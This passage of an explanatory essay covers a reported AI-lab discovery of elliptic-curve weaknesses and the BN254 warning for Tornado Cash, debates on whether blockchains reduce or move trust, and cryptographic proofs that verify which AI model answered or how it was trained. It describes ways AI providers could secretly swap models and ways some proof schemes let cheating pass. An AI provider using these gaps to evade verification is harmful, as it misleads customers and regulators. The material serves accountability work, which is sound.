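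The agencies did not identify the affected systems (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). One hint is that the NSA, in its guidance, told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But government systems have their own list of approved methods, so an instruction to remove a method does not prove that anyone has broken it.

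A day later NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing research that Anthropic had reported. It was probably referring to papers Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. Outside cryptographers found those papers interesting but no threat to systems in use. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that NIST did not seem to address the private discoveries.

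On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were in "the underlying mathematics", where they "have always existed". They also said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods.

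The companies appear to take the problem seriously, since they now intend to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. US and British authorities had set a goal of the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

The Ethereum Foundation, which funds much of Ethereum's development, went further on 6 December, when its researchers warned that the BN254 curve "should now be treated as insecure". *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the danger comes from today's computers, not quantum ones. The foundation told Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money over the coming weeks without panicking, and said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were unaffected.

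White notes that the foundation did not explain the weakness or estimate the cost of an attack. But Justin Drake, a researcher there, wrote in a personal post that he saw a "material chance" that somebody could drain Tornado Cash with one forged proof, for far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars it held.

### How much outsiders could infer

The foundation's warning came a day after the AI companies' statement, and BN254 may well be one of the systems the companies' models weakened, but none of the three announcements establishes that.

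Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that somebody may have found an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a curve many websites use, was broken. He added that cryptographers call a system broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if nobody could carry it out in practice.

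Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had more information because the company had received a confidential briefing. He told people to assume that the problem affected anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common method, in posts quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies confirmed their findings two days after those interviews, but the findings do not amount to a practical attack on encryption in general.

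Blockchains use several different curves, and a weakness in one need not extend to the others:

| Curve | Main use | Public position on 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BN254 | Proofs in Tornado Cash and other applications | The Ethereum Foundation advises treating it as insecure |
| BLS12-381 | Signatures of Ethereum's validators | Buterin considers it less safe than before |
| secp256k1 | Signatures of Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets | The foundation says ordinary wallets are unaffected; Prince's advice covers all elliptic curves |
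| P-256 | Secure websites | Schneier's source calls it broken; no official confirmation |

The second row qualifies the foundation's reassurance about Ethereum. Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, reported on 7 December that Buterin no longer regarded the validators' cryptography as comfortably safe, and that Ethereum's plans were moving towards hash-based methods. The two positions are compatible, because a system can be safe enough to use today and still need replacing soon.

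BN254 was already the weakest of the four. Security of *n* bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^*n* steps. Many software libraries adopted BN254 as a 128-bit curve, but a faster attack published in 2016 exploits the larger number system into which the curve's pairing maps points. *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (2026), a draft internet standard, puts BN254's security at no more than 100 bits. Zellic's *BN254 security level*, a note from a security audit, estimates 102 bits and says Zcash switched to BLS12-381 for this reason.

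At the rate the Bitcoin network was making guesses in July 2026, 2^128 steps would take 12 billion years, and 2^100 steps about 46 years. A step in an attack on BN254 differs from a Bitcoin guess, but a theft would still have been impractical at 100 bits. If Drake is right about the cost, someone has found a much faster attack.

Developers kept using the BN254 curve largely because Ethereum made it cheap to use. Ethereum has had built-in functions for BN254 since 2017 but had none for BLS12-381 until 2025.

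The warnings put people who believe in "don't trust, verify" in an awkward position, since they had to decide whether to move their money on the word of a foundation that showed no evidence. Someone who can break a curve can prove it without revealing the method. Outsiders choose a random point, and the person claiming the attack returns its discrete logarithm, which anyone can check instantly. Anthropic and OpenAI offered no such demonstration. They may have had good reasons, since it could be expensive and would show hostile governments that the search was worthwhile.

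Independent confirmation may also become harder to get. Soghoian writes that he understands those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. He also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' research on AI and cryptography, and had proposed that researchers hold security clearances and give it a first look at future findings. The companies had argued a day earlier that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They also said that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", but outsiders can't tell which systems have survived if the attempts are secret.

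### Contracts that nobody can repair

Tornado Cash held about $491 million at the time of the warning, by White's figures. Railgun and Privacy Pools, two other privacy tools that use BN254, held about $87 million and $9 million.

If an application's administrators can replace its code, they can move it to another curve. Tornado Cash's developers gave up that power in May 2020, after the setup ceremony, so that users would not have to trust them. So the contracts that hold the deposits will keep accepting BN254 proofs for as long as Ethereum runs. The token holders, whose vote an attacker captured in 2023, can't change those contracts either.

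In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the contracts, partly because nobody could own or control them. Because the developers lack that control, they could not have obeyed an order to freeze a thief's deposit, and they cannot now protect honest users' deposits.

Depositors can still protect themselves by withdrawing. Those who withdraw last run the greatest risk, because a forger would take whatever the others had left. But rushing can weaken a depositor's privacy. A withdrawal is private only because any earlier depositor could have made it, and someone who withdraws several deposits at once may make it easy to guess which were theirs. People who no longer follow the news, or who are in prison or dead, will not withdraw, and nobody can move their money to safety without using the flaw as a thief would.

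Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that organisations should be able to change algorithms quickly instead of relying on any single one. A bank can do that with an ordinary software update, but a smart contract's algorithms can be changed only if somebody has kept the power to update its code, which Tornado Cash's developers gave up.

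## Was trust removed, reduced or only moved?

Tornado Cash's developers gave up control of its contracts in 2020 so that users would not have to trust them. In December 2026 those users had to rely on the Ethereum Foundation, which told them to withdraw their money but did not explain the danger. Critics could fairly say that trust had only moved, though defenders could answer that for six years nobody at the project had been able to take the deposits, as FTX's managers did.

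Few people who have studied the question claim that blockchains eliminated trust. Buterin (2015), in *Visions, Part 2*, described that claim as the predictable answer of the average enthusiast, and Szabo has long said that no system is fully trustless. The serious disagreement is over whether blockchains reduced the need for trust, turned trust into something else, or moved it to people who are harder to hold to account.

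### The case that trust only moved

Bruce Schneier's *Blockchain and Trust* (2019) describes how people get one another to behave well. Morals and reputation are enough in a small community. Larger ones also need institutions, which make and enforce laws, and security systems such as locks, alarms and audits. A bank uses all of these. Its managers care about their reputation, regulators supervise them, the law limits what a customer can lose to fraud, and the vault has a lock. In Schneier's view, blockchain enthusiasts treated the security technology alone as trust, but "verification isn't the same as trust".

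Users of a blockchain have to rely on its cryptography, software, computers and network. If any of these fails, they can lose everything, and nobody has to compensate them. Most users can't audit the code, so they choose a wallet or an exchange by its reputation, as they would choose a bank. People also still have to decide when to override the rules, as Ethereum's users did after the DAO theft.

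Schneier adds that irreversible payments fit badly with a banking system built on reversible ones. A buyer who pays for bitcoin by card can cancel the payment and keep the coins. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, lost $70,000 of bitcoin this way. Schneier therefore advises anyone considering a blockchain to ask what the system would look like without one. He thought all of the many applications he had examined could have been equally secure without a blockchain.

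Legal critics focus on who is responsible for a failure. In *Cryptocurrency and the Myth of the Trustless Transaction*, Bratspies finds several layers of trust in cryptocurrencies, beginning with trust in the blockchain itself. Walch wants the law to treat leading developers as fiduciaries. Ferreira argues that the new gatekeepers are also hard to inspect. The Ethereum Foundation discloses little about how it makes decisions, and outsiders often can't tell who owns a mining business or who pays a Bitcoin developer.

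Ferreira's most striking example is EOS, a blockchain whose creators raised $4 billion. Its coin holders elect "block producers" to run it. Soon after the launch in 2018, the producers froze some accounts without official authorisation. In 2019 they adopted a new constitution after a vote with a turnout of 1.74%. The existing constitution required 15%. The new one dropped the ban on buying votes, and by 2020 the two largest producers were casting 90% to 95% of their votes for each other.

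The thefts of 2026 support much of this case, but Schneier's warning that customers of a hacked exchange lose all their money was too strong. Binance's customers apparently lost no coins, because the company covered the loss from its treasury. Mt. Gox's customers began to get some of theirs back from a bankruptcy trustee after ten years. An institution paid in both cases, which fits Schneier's larger point about institutions.

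His argument is weakest on the shared record. Bob's full node checks Alice's signature and the supply of coins without a bank, and no other company has taken the bank's place in that step. Bob does rely on the programmers who wrote the node's software, but a bank's customers also rely on programmers.

### Trust and confidence

De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2020), in *Blockchain as a confidence machine*, argue that "trustless" describes only what a blockchain is supposed to do without. They argue that it produces confidence, which the sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished from trust. Trust is a decision to make oneself vulnerable to someone who may not act as hoped. Parents who hire a babysitter know that the choice could turn out badly, and will partly blame themselves if it does. Confidence is an expectation so settled that there seems to be nothing to decide. Someone who takes money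 from a cash machine expects the right amount without thinking about any particular banker, and blames the system if it is wrong.

In these terms, a blockchain is a "confidence machine". Its behaviour is predictable because it uses cryptography and a consensus procedure, and because every node runs programs identically. Anyone who understands Bitcoin's rules can predict how many new coins the next block will create, without having to trust a central banker. But the prediction holds only while miners don't collude and developers don't change the rules against users' wishes. Confidence in a blockchain therefore depends on trust in miners and developers, as well as in large exchanges, coin holders and regulators.

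De Filippi and her colleagues compare developers to a plumber. A client may be confident that the plumber can mend a pipe, but would need a good deal of trust to leave a child with the plumber. Likewise, coin owners can have good reason to rely on developers' programming without knowing how the developers will use their political influence.

The distinction explains why the COLDCARD thefts shocked people who had taken every precaution. They had stopped thinking of the device as a risk. It also shows the limits of confidence, which people can have for good or bad reasons. A user who has never had a problem may feel as confident as one who has checked every block, without having verified anything. De Filippi (2022) acknowledged in a later report that most people do not understand the technology and blindly trust it to be trustless.

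*How to Govern the Confidence Machine?* (2025), by the same three scholars, places blockchains in a longer history. The early web let strangers publish whatever they liked, and fraud spread. Companies such as Facebook and Uber then policed their own platforms, which made dealing with strangers easier but left users exposed to the companies. Blockchains were meant to remove that exposure, but they newly exposed users to miners, developers and large coin holders.

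They also point out that when a company's rules say nothing about a situation, a judge can still ask whether its directors acted loyally and carefully. A DAO that consists only of its smart contracts has no such duties to fall back on.

Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, gives the law a still larger role. He describes blockchains as a new way of arranging trust, alongside personal relationships, states that enforce contracts, and intermediaries such as card companies. People can rely on the record without relying on any particular person who keeps it. But the record is only part of the system. In a talk summarised in CITP's *The Trust Architecture of Blockchain*, Werbach gave the example of QuadrigaCX, an exchange that claimed millions of dollars in cryptocurrency had been lost when its chief executive died.

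In *Trust, But Verify: Why the Blockchain Needs the Law* (2018), Werbach writes that blockchains may supplement, complement or substitute for legal enforcement, but could be dangerous if cut off from it entirely. He predicts in his book *The Blockchain and the New Architecture of Trust* that systems which ignore the law will probably fail or end up on the margins of the economy. In *People don't trust blockchain systems*, published in The Conversation, he also questions whether less trust is always better. He writes that economists often treat trust as a cost because it takes effort to establish, but that people want to use systems they can trust.

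### The case that trust was reduced

Szabo asks how many people can take part in an institution before worrying about one another outweighs the benefits. Without special institutions or technology, the limit is around 150 people. Anything that makes people less vulnerable to one another raises that limit. Szabo includes the law, since it protects people from violence, theft and fraud. He therefore draws a less sharp contrast between technology and institutions than the slogan "Don't trust, verify" does.

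Szabo argues that Bitcoin replaced one fully trusted intermediary with many partially trusted ones. Someone in Albania can use it to pay someone in Zimbabwe while depending very little on banks or courts in either country. The computing is enormously wasteful, but he thinks the exchange is worthwhile because computers cost much less than accountants, lawyers and police.

Szabo acknowledges that some trust remains, calling miners "partially trusted fiduciaries" and noting that non-experts have to take developers' word for much of what the software does, as lay people do with scientists. Szabo also warned in 2017, two years before FTX opened, that any new company holding customers' money without the usual bureaucracy of accountants and regulators could become the next Mt. Gox.

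Custody failures are therefore consistent with Szabo's theory, but they limit how many people benefit from it. Werbach said in the Princeton talk that 80% of bitcoin users rely on centralised key storage.

A contributor to the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist (2015) replied to this objection that people can build trusted services on top of a system that needs little trust, but that the reverse does not seem possible. A Bitcoin owner who loses faith in an exchange can move the coins to a private wallet. This option may protect even people who never use it, since an exchange that mistreats its customers can lose them quickly. But customers can leave only while the exchange allows withdrawals, which Binance stopped after coins were stolen from it, so the threat of leaving is weakest when customers need it most.

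### Counting who has to behave well

"Reduced" is a vague claim unless somebody can say by how much. Buterin proposed a way to compare systems in a 2020 essay, "Trust Models", which HackerNoon republished as *Do Trust Models Deserve Their Title*. He defines trust as any assumption about how other people will behave, and asks:

1. How many people have to behave as expected?
2. Out of how many?
3. What would motivate them? Is the pursuit of profit enough, or do they have to be altruistic, and must they act independently?
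4. How badly does the system fail if they don't?

Buterin's shorthand for trust gives the number of people who must behave as expected, out of the total involved. An ordinary company is "1 of 1". A system that needs all *N* people to perform and has no backup is "*N* of *N*", which he calls dystopian. Blockchain consensus is "*N*/2 of *N*" because it needs about half of its participants. Tornado Cash's setup ceremony was "1 of *N*" because one honest participant was enough. A check that users run themselves is "0 of *N*".

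Buterin considers relying on at least one of many parties to behave as expected (1 of *N*) much closer to relying on no one (0 of *N*) than to relying on a single party (1 of 1). A user whose wallet can check the answers it receives may get blockchain data from any of a hundred servers and can switch if one refuses to reply, whereas a customer who depends on a single company has no alternative if it refuses.

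For the fourth question, he separates liveness failures, in which users temporarily can't do something, from safety failures, in which something happens that the system was meant to prevent. A frozen withdrawal is a liveness failure and a theft is a safety failure. Applied to some familiar systems, the questions give these answers:

| System | Who has to behave well | Main motive | What happens otherwise |
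|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | 1 of 1 | Profit, under a regulator's supervision | Payments may stop; deposit insurance repays most customers |
| Exchange account | 1 of 1 | Profit and reputation | Customers may lose their coins; repayment depends on the company's assets |
| Bridge needing 5 of 9 signatures | 5 of 9 | Fees and reputation | Five dishonest signers can take all the deposits; five absent ones can freeze them |
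| Full node checking that a payment is valid | 0 of *N* | None needed | A bug in the node's own software could let a false payment through |
| Full node relying on a payment to stay in the chain | More than half of mining power | Mining rewards | A recent payment may disappear |

The bank and the exchange score the same on the first two questions, but a failure is usually much worse for the exchange's customers. Most of that difference comes from bank supervision and deposit insurance, which supports Schneier's and Werbach's arguments. The full node has two rows because verification can establish that a payment is valid, but not that it won't be reversed later.

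Buterin notes that even in the 0 of *N* row, users depend on a few competent people, out of everyone who might read the code, to find its bugs. Moving another part of the system from 1 of *N* to 0 of *N* may therefore add little security, even if it takes a lot of work.

Spode, in *Explore the Vitalki Buterin trust model*, objects that expecting someone to behave in a certain way is different from trusting them. A shopkeeper may expect a known thief to steal without trusting him. Spode concludes that decentralised finance has only redistributed trust. Buterin's broad definition of trust does little harm for listing everything that could go wrong, but the scores don't measure an amount of trust. Someone who relies on five strangers instead of one supervised bank is not obviously safer.

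### Tests for a trustless design

By November 2025 Buterin thought Ethereum was becoming dependent on a few companies. With Yoav Weiss and Marissa Posner, he published the *Trustless Manifesto*, which requires a trustless system to have no critical secrets, no indispensable intermediaries and no unverifiable outcomes. According to Blockworks, the manifesto compares Ethereum with email. Email's open rules still let anyone run a mail server, but spam filters and blocklists have made this nearly impossible for ordinary people, so most use a large provider.

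A Binance account fails all three tests because the company holds the keys, only the company can pay out, and customers can't check everything it owes. Kelp DAO's bridge failed the second because a single verifier had to approve every transfer. Tornado Cash's deposit contracts come much closer to passing, since depositors keep their own secrets, no company has to approve a withdrawal, and every Ethereum node checks the proof. But nobody can repair these contracts, and the Ethereum Foundation told people to leave them, so a design can meet the manifesto's standards and still be dangerous to use.

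In December 2025 Buterin argued for a further condition, that people should be able to understand the protocol. If only a handful of experts can follow all of it, everyone else has to take their word for what it does. He therefore wanted Ethereum to become simpler.

Critics can answer that this concedes their main point. De Filippi and her colleagues had already cited Luhmann's view that even a perfectly transparent system may be too complex for one person to analyse, or not worth the effort. If Ethereum were simpler, thousands of people might understand it instead of dozens, but most owners still would not.

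People can also ignore what is easy to see. Ferreira describes Anchor, an application on the Terra blockchain that promised depositors 19.5% a year. By April 2022 it was paying out $6 million a day in subsidies, which anyone could see on the blockchain. Participants didn't need to understand any cryptography to ask where the interest came from, yet the collapse that followed in May surprised most of them and destroyed about $50 billion.

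Buterin's argument could still hold if only a few good readers check the code, because a simpler protocol should attract more of them and give each a better chance of finding a mistake. This is plausible but hard to measure. Bitcoin's protocol is simpler than Ethereum's and has many expert readers, yet its inflation bug went unnoticed for about a year. A simple protocol can also move complexity elsewhere. Bitcoin owners who want features that Bitcoin lacks may turn to companies or to separate networks such as Liquid, which can have their own flaws.

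### Do many parties fail separately?

A thief should find it harder to corrupt five signers than a single company. But the shorthand "5 of 9" doesn't show whether the signers act independently, which is Buterin's third question.

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance each year of gaining control of any one signer. If the nine are independent, the chance of getting at least five is

P = Σ(k=5..9) C(9,k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(9−k) ≈ 0.000033

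where C(9,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* signers from nine. This is about one in 30,000. Now suppose one company runs four of the nine, as at Ronin. The thief needs only that company and any one of the other five signers, and the chance rises to 0.05 × (1 − 0.95^5), or about one in 88.

| Arrangement of a 5-of-9 bridge | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Nine independent signers | 1 in 30,000 |
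| One company controls four signers | 1 in 88 |
| One company controls five signers | 1 in 20 |
| Nine separate owners, with a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes them all | 1 in 100 |

If one company controls five signers, users are no safer than with a single signer. In the last row, adding signers barely helps because the shared flaw accounts for almost all of the risk. A network that required 100 signatures out of 150 would still have a one in 100 chance of theft. Chainflip had this requirement, and a flaw in one shared program was apparently enough to defeat it.

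Parties with different owners and different software can also have the same incentives. UMA's penalty for voting with the minority pushes all its voters toward the same answer, and EOS's two largest producers both gained from supporting each other. If one reward or penalty can sway all the parties, an attacker doesn't need to corrupt each one separately.

Differences between the parties offer protection. Several teams write Ethereum's node software, so the flaw in Besu could have affected only nodes running Besu. Bitcoin's largest mining pools have different operators, and nobody is known to have used their combined power to steal, though fear of a price collapse may also explain this.

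This evidence supports Szabo's reading for Bitcoin's shared record and Schneier's for many bridges and shared wallets, where a single company or program could undo the protection. It probably overstates how often spreading trust fails, because successful thefts make the news, while a thief who corrupts three signers and then gives up may go unnoticed.

### Is the law a substitute or a complement?

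Schneier and Werbach think that code can't take the place of courts, though some early enthusiasts hoped it would. Szabo's position is closer to theirs than his reputation suggests. He opposes changing a blockchain's rules to reverse a payment. Instead, he thinks a court that finds a payment wrongful should order the recipient to send the coins back, or seize that person's keys.

Courts and code can work together, as in the attempt to use Circle's control of its token to recover money stolen from Binance. This requires a person or company that the authorities can act against. Werbach said in the Princeton talk that regulators had often found one, even in systems that looked decentralised.

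The law offers users less protection where nobody is in charge. In the Tulip Trading case, England's High Court rejected the claim, not accepting that owners entrust their coins to Bitcoin's developers, a changing group whose members nobody has fully identified. The Court of Appeal later found the claim arguable. The European Union's main cryptocurrency regulation, MiCA, excludes services provided "in a fully decentralized manner without any intermediary", as de Filippi and her colleagues point out. Developers who give up control so that users need not trust them may therefore leave those users without their best target for a lawsuit.

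Replacing people with software can also weaken a fraud claim, as the acquittal in the Mango Markets case showed. The law does not automatically cover abuses that the code fails to prevent, so designers may have to arrange legal protection themselves, for example by publishing terms that borrowers must accept.

But a government can pressure anyone whom a court can hold responsible. After the council froze the ether stolen from Kelp DAO, an American court soon barred its return to the victims. Most of the evidence that law and code work well together comes from countries with fairly dependable courts. People whose own government wants to seize their savings have more reason to prefer a system in which nobody can carry out a seizure order.

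## What could cryptographic proofs show about an AI developer or system?

Customers of an AI company have much the same problem as customers of an exchange. They send a prompt and get text back, but the work happens on somebody else's computers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without customers noticing. The provider could switch to a smaller model when demand is high, store the model's numbers less precisely, drop the earlier part of a long conversation, or reuse an answer it gave to someone else. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that routing services, which pass requests on to a developer's model, could secretly substitute another model to cut costs.

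Authors want to know whether a company trained a model on their books, and businesses want to know what happens to the documents they upload. A regulator may need to confirm that the model on sale is the one that passed a safety test.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and dozens of colleagues, argued that developers' published principles were not enough and that developers should make claims outsiders could check. Four of its ten recommendations were for institutional measures, such as outside audits and rewards for finding flaws. The other six concerned software and hardware, including work on secure chips and on ways of using data without exposing it. Researchers have since built working versions of several of the technical proposals.

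### Proving which model answered

A language model is a very long calculation with billions of fixed numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. It writes in tokens, which in this field are words or parts of words and have nothing to do with coins. A provider can prove that a reply came from a particular set of weights as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, for example the root of a Merkle tree. If it later changes a weight, the commitment no longer matches.
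2. A customer sends a prompt. The provider runs the model and records every intermediate result.
3. The provider's software produces a proof that each result follows from the earlier ones, starting from the prompt and the committed weights.
4. The customer checks the proof against the prompt, the reply and the commitment, without needing the weights.

Most of the calculation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier confirm such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover claims that *f*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy* adds up to 11 over the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1:

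| Round | The prover sends | The verifier checks | The verifier then picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5*x* + 3, the sum over both values of *y* | At *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 it gives 3 + 8 = 11 | *x* = 7, where it gives 38 |
| 2 | 10*y* + 14, which is *f* with *x* = 7 | At *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 it gives 14 + 24 = 38 | *y* = 4, where it gives 54 |
| End | Nothing more | *f*(7, 4) = 14 + 12 + 28 = 54 | |

A prover who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a different line in the first round. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false claim passes that round only if the verifier picks the point where they cross. In real systems the verifier picks from a very large range, about 2^124 numbers in one recent design. Each round halves the problem, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. For steps that are awkward to write as sums, such as turning scores into probabilities, the prover shows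 that every input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

The prover does far more work than the verifier. Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that AI chips are fast because they use 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proofs need numbers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate result. Proving one small training step of a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and the work fits on one chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

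### How much the proofs cost

According to the survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), zkLLM, published in 2024, was the first system that could prove the output of a 13-billion-parameter model. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate from the paper on TOPLOC, another method of checking replies, that zkLLM would need 23 days to make commitments and then 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens. That estimate assumes that the whole procedure is repeated for every token. But a provider has to commit to the weights only once, and a single pass through the model can cover all the tokens of a finished reply. The true total is therefore closer to 15 minutes than to six weeks.

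Speeds have improved a great deal since then:

| System | Model | Approximate time to prove 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 6.5 minutes |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 0.27 billion | 12 minutes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 23 seconds |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 9 seconds |

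The times are for different hardware and slightly different claims. DeepProve's times are for ordinary processors, and the others are for a single graphics chip. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, handles 24 texts at once, and its model uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token.

Checking a proof is much quicker than making one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to make a zkLLM proof for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 seconds to check it. DeepProve's proofs take between one and four seconds to check. Sable's take about 19 seconds on one processor core, and each is 135 megabytes, which is too large to send with every reply.

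*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the reply, and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Few providers would accept such costs for every reply, but proving one reply in a thousand at these rates would add only about 4% to 10% to the computing bill. Customers would have to choose which replies to challenge after receiving them. Otherwise, the provider could use the promised model for only those replies. The provider would also have to keep enough records to repeat each calculation.

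No large provider seems to offer this yet. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of tools for governing AI systems in use, found in September that none of the four vendors it examined sold proofs of this kind, and rated the method "Requires R&D". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) had described DeepProve as early-stage infrastructure in June. FlashProve and Sable came out after both reviews and are still prototypes, but they cover models of a size that companies sell.

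### What an inference proof leaves out

Each system proves a precise claim, which can be narrower than "this model wrote this reply". By default, FlashProve processes up to 1,024 tokens of text and checks only the next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. Solberg points out that FlashProve would accept a reply that the provider had cut short. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and FlashProve doesn't check that choice. Sable checks all the tokens, the random choices and where the reply ends.

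However, Sable's proofs reveal some information about the calculation, and about 19,000 of them would be enough to reconstruct the model's weights. That doesn't matter for open models, whose weights anyone can download, but it makes Sable unsuitable for most commercial ones. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but each commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches of proofs. At 24 texts a batch, a service proving a million replies a day would need a new commitment after about 16 days.

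Both systems also prove the output of a modified model. AI chips normally use rounded decimals, and the last digits of a sum can depend on the order in which the chip adds the numbers. A proof requires one exact answer, so the developers replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to run that version for its customers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 gives the same most likely next token as the original 86% of the time. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, so the change may matter little in practice.

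Song, an independent researcher, objects that a provider who honestly runs the ordinary version will sometimes be unable to produce a proof, and that each such failure reveals something about the hidden calculation. In Song's own design, the provider runs the ordinary model and commits to a record of each reply. Software then proves randomly chosen pieces of that record, allowing for rounding. If half of the work is false, each sample has an even chance of finding a false piece, and the chance that 105 samples all miss is 2^−105. A dishonest provider could keep altering the record until the random choice suited it, but even after 2^64 attempts its chance of success would be 2^−41, less than one in a trillion.

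This flexibility would let a provider replace just under half of the work in every reply and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 691 samples instead of 105 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. The method is also slow for now. A proof for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

Customers who can accept still weaker evidence can have it almost immediately. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method in which the provider hashes its record of the calculation in about 6 milliseconds. The provider then reveals the numbers along a randomly chosen path through the model, and the customer checks them in 12 milliseconds. The method catches cheating only with some probability, and each check exposes a few of the weights.

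### Which of these proofs use BN254

Some published systems have a more urgent problem. DeepProve, ZKTorch and EZKL (a popular tool whose proofs an Ethereum contract can check) use the elliptic curve BN254. Abrams reported that the Ethereum Foundation considers this curve vulnerable to today's computers. zkLLM and VeriLoRA, a system for proving training steps, use another curve, BLS12-381, which Buterin considers less safe than before. Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions instead of elliptic curves.

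Someone who could break BN254 with a practical amount of computation could forge a DeepProve proof that a company's model had written a reply it never produced. An old proof would still be good evidence if somebody had timestamped it before the attack existed, but outsiders wouldn't know when the attack first existed.

Unlike Tornado Cash's developers, the people who maintain these tools can change them. Xia and colleagues say the choice of commitment is largely independent of the rest of the proof. They tested one system on a single block of a language model, first with elliptic curves and then with hashes. The hash version's proofs were about seven times larger, but took a third less time to make and 60% less time to check. The hash version also used smaller numbers, which accounted for part of the speedup. A provider that switched would have to commit to its weights again, which took DeepProve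 five to eight minutes even for a very small model.

Hash-based systems also have risks. Solberg's security analysis assumes that the hash function is perfectly random, and Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov's 2025 attack exploited this kind of assumption. Anthropic's researchers had a computer check the mathematical proof that FlashProve's method is sound, but they could only test the program that implements the method.

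### Proofs about training and audits

An inference proof doesn't show how the company produced the weights. Suppose a photographer wants to know whether a company trained an image model on her pictures, and the company wants to keep its data secret. Suppakit Waiwitlikhit, Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed a solution in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). The company publishes commitments to its dataset and its weights, with a zero-knowledge proof that training on that dataset produced those weights. The photographer can then ask, for example, whether any image in the dataset closely resembles hers. The company runs the search privately and publishes the answer with a second proof.

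Without the first proof, the company could answer truthfully about a clean dataset that it had never used. Together, the two proofs link the answer to the model, but they reveal the model's design and don't show who owned the data or whether its labels were accurate. The researchers proved the training of image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are much smaller than today's language models.

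Later systems prove single steps of fine-tuning, in which a company adjusts an existing model for a new purpose. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers a common method that changes only a small add-on to the model. Proving one step took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps on the larger model would take nearly three days to prove. Xia and colleagues say that proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as performing it. They also describe a rival system, VFT, that takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove a step and can combine the steps into a single certificate for the whole run.

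If a large model took three months to train from scratch, proving that run on the same machines would take 250 years at the same thousandfold slowdown.

Other researchers avoid the problem by proving something about the finished model. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer commits to a model, and an auditor chooses texts on which to test it. The developer then proves how well the model predicts them. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how long training took. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a text of 512 tokens, Xia and colleagues list 131 seconds to prove the parts of the calculation that the system covers and less than half a second to check them. The 131 seconds is the sum of separate timings of each operation on made-up data, so a complete audit could take longer. The audit tests only how well the model performs, so a company could pass it with a model trained on stolen books.

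Tobin South and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers could back up their published test scores in a similar way. The developer proves that the committed model produced each answer on a standard test, and publishes the score with the proofs. A customer who later receives a reply with a proof for the same commitment knows that it came from the model that earned the score. The regulator could use this to check whether the model on sale is the one that passed. The proofs wouldn't show whether the developer had trained the model on the test questions.

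### Sealed hardware

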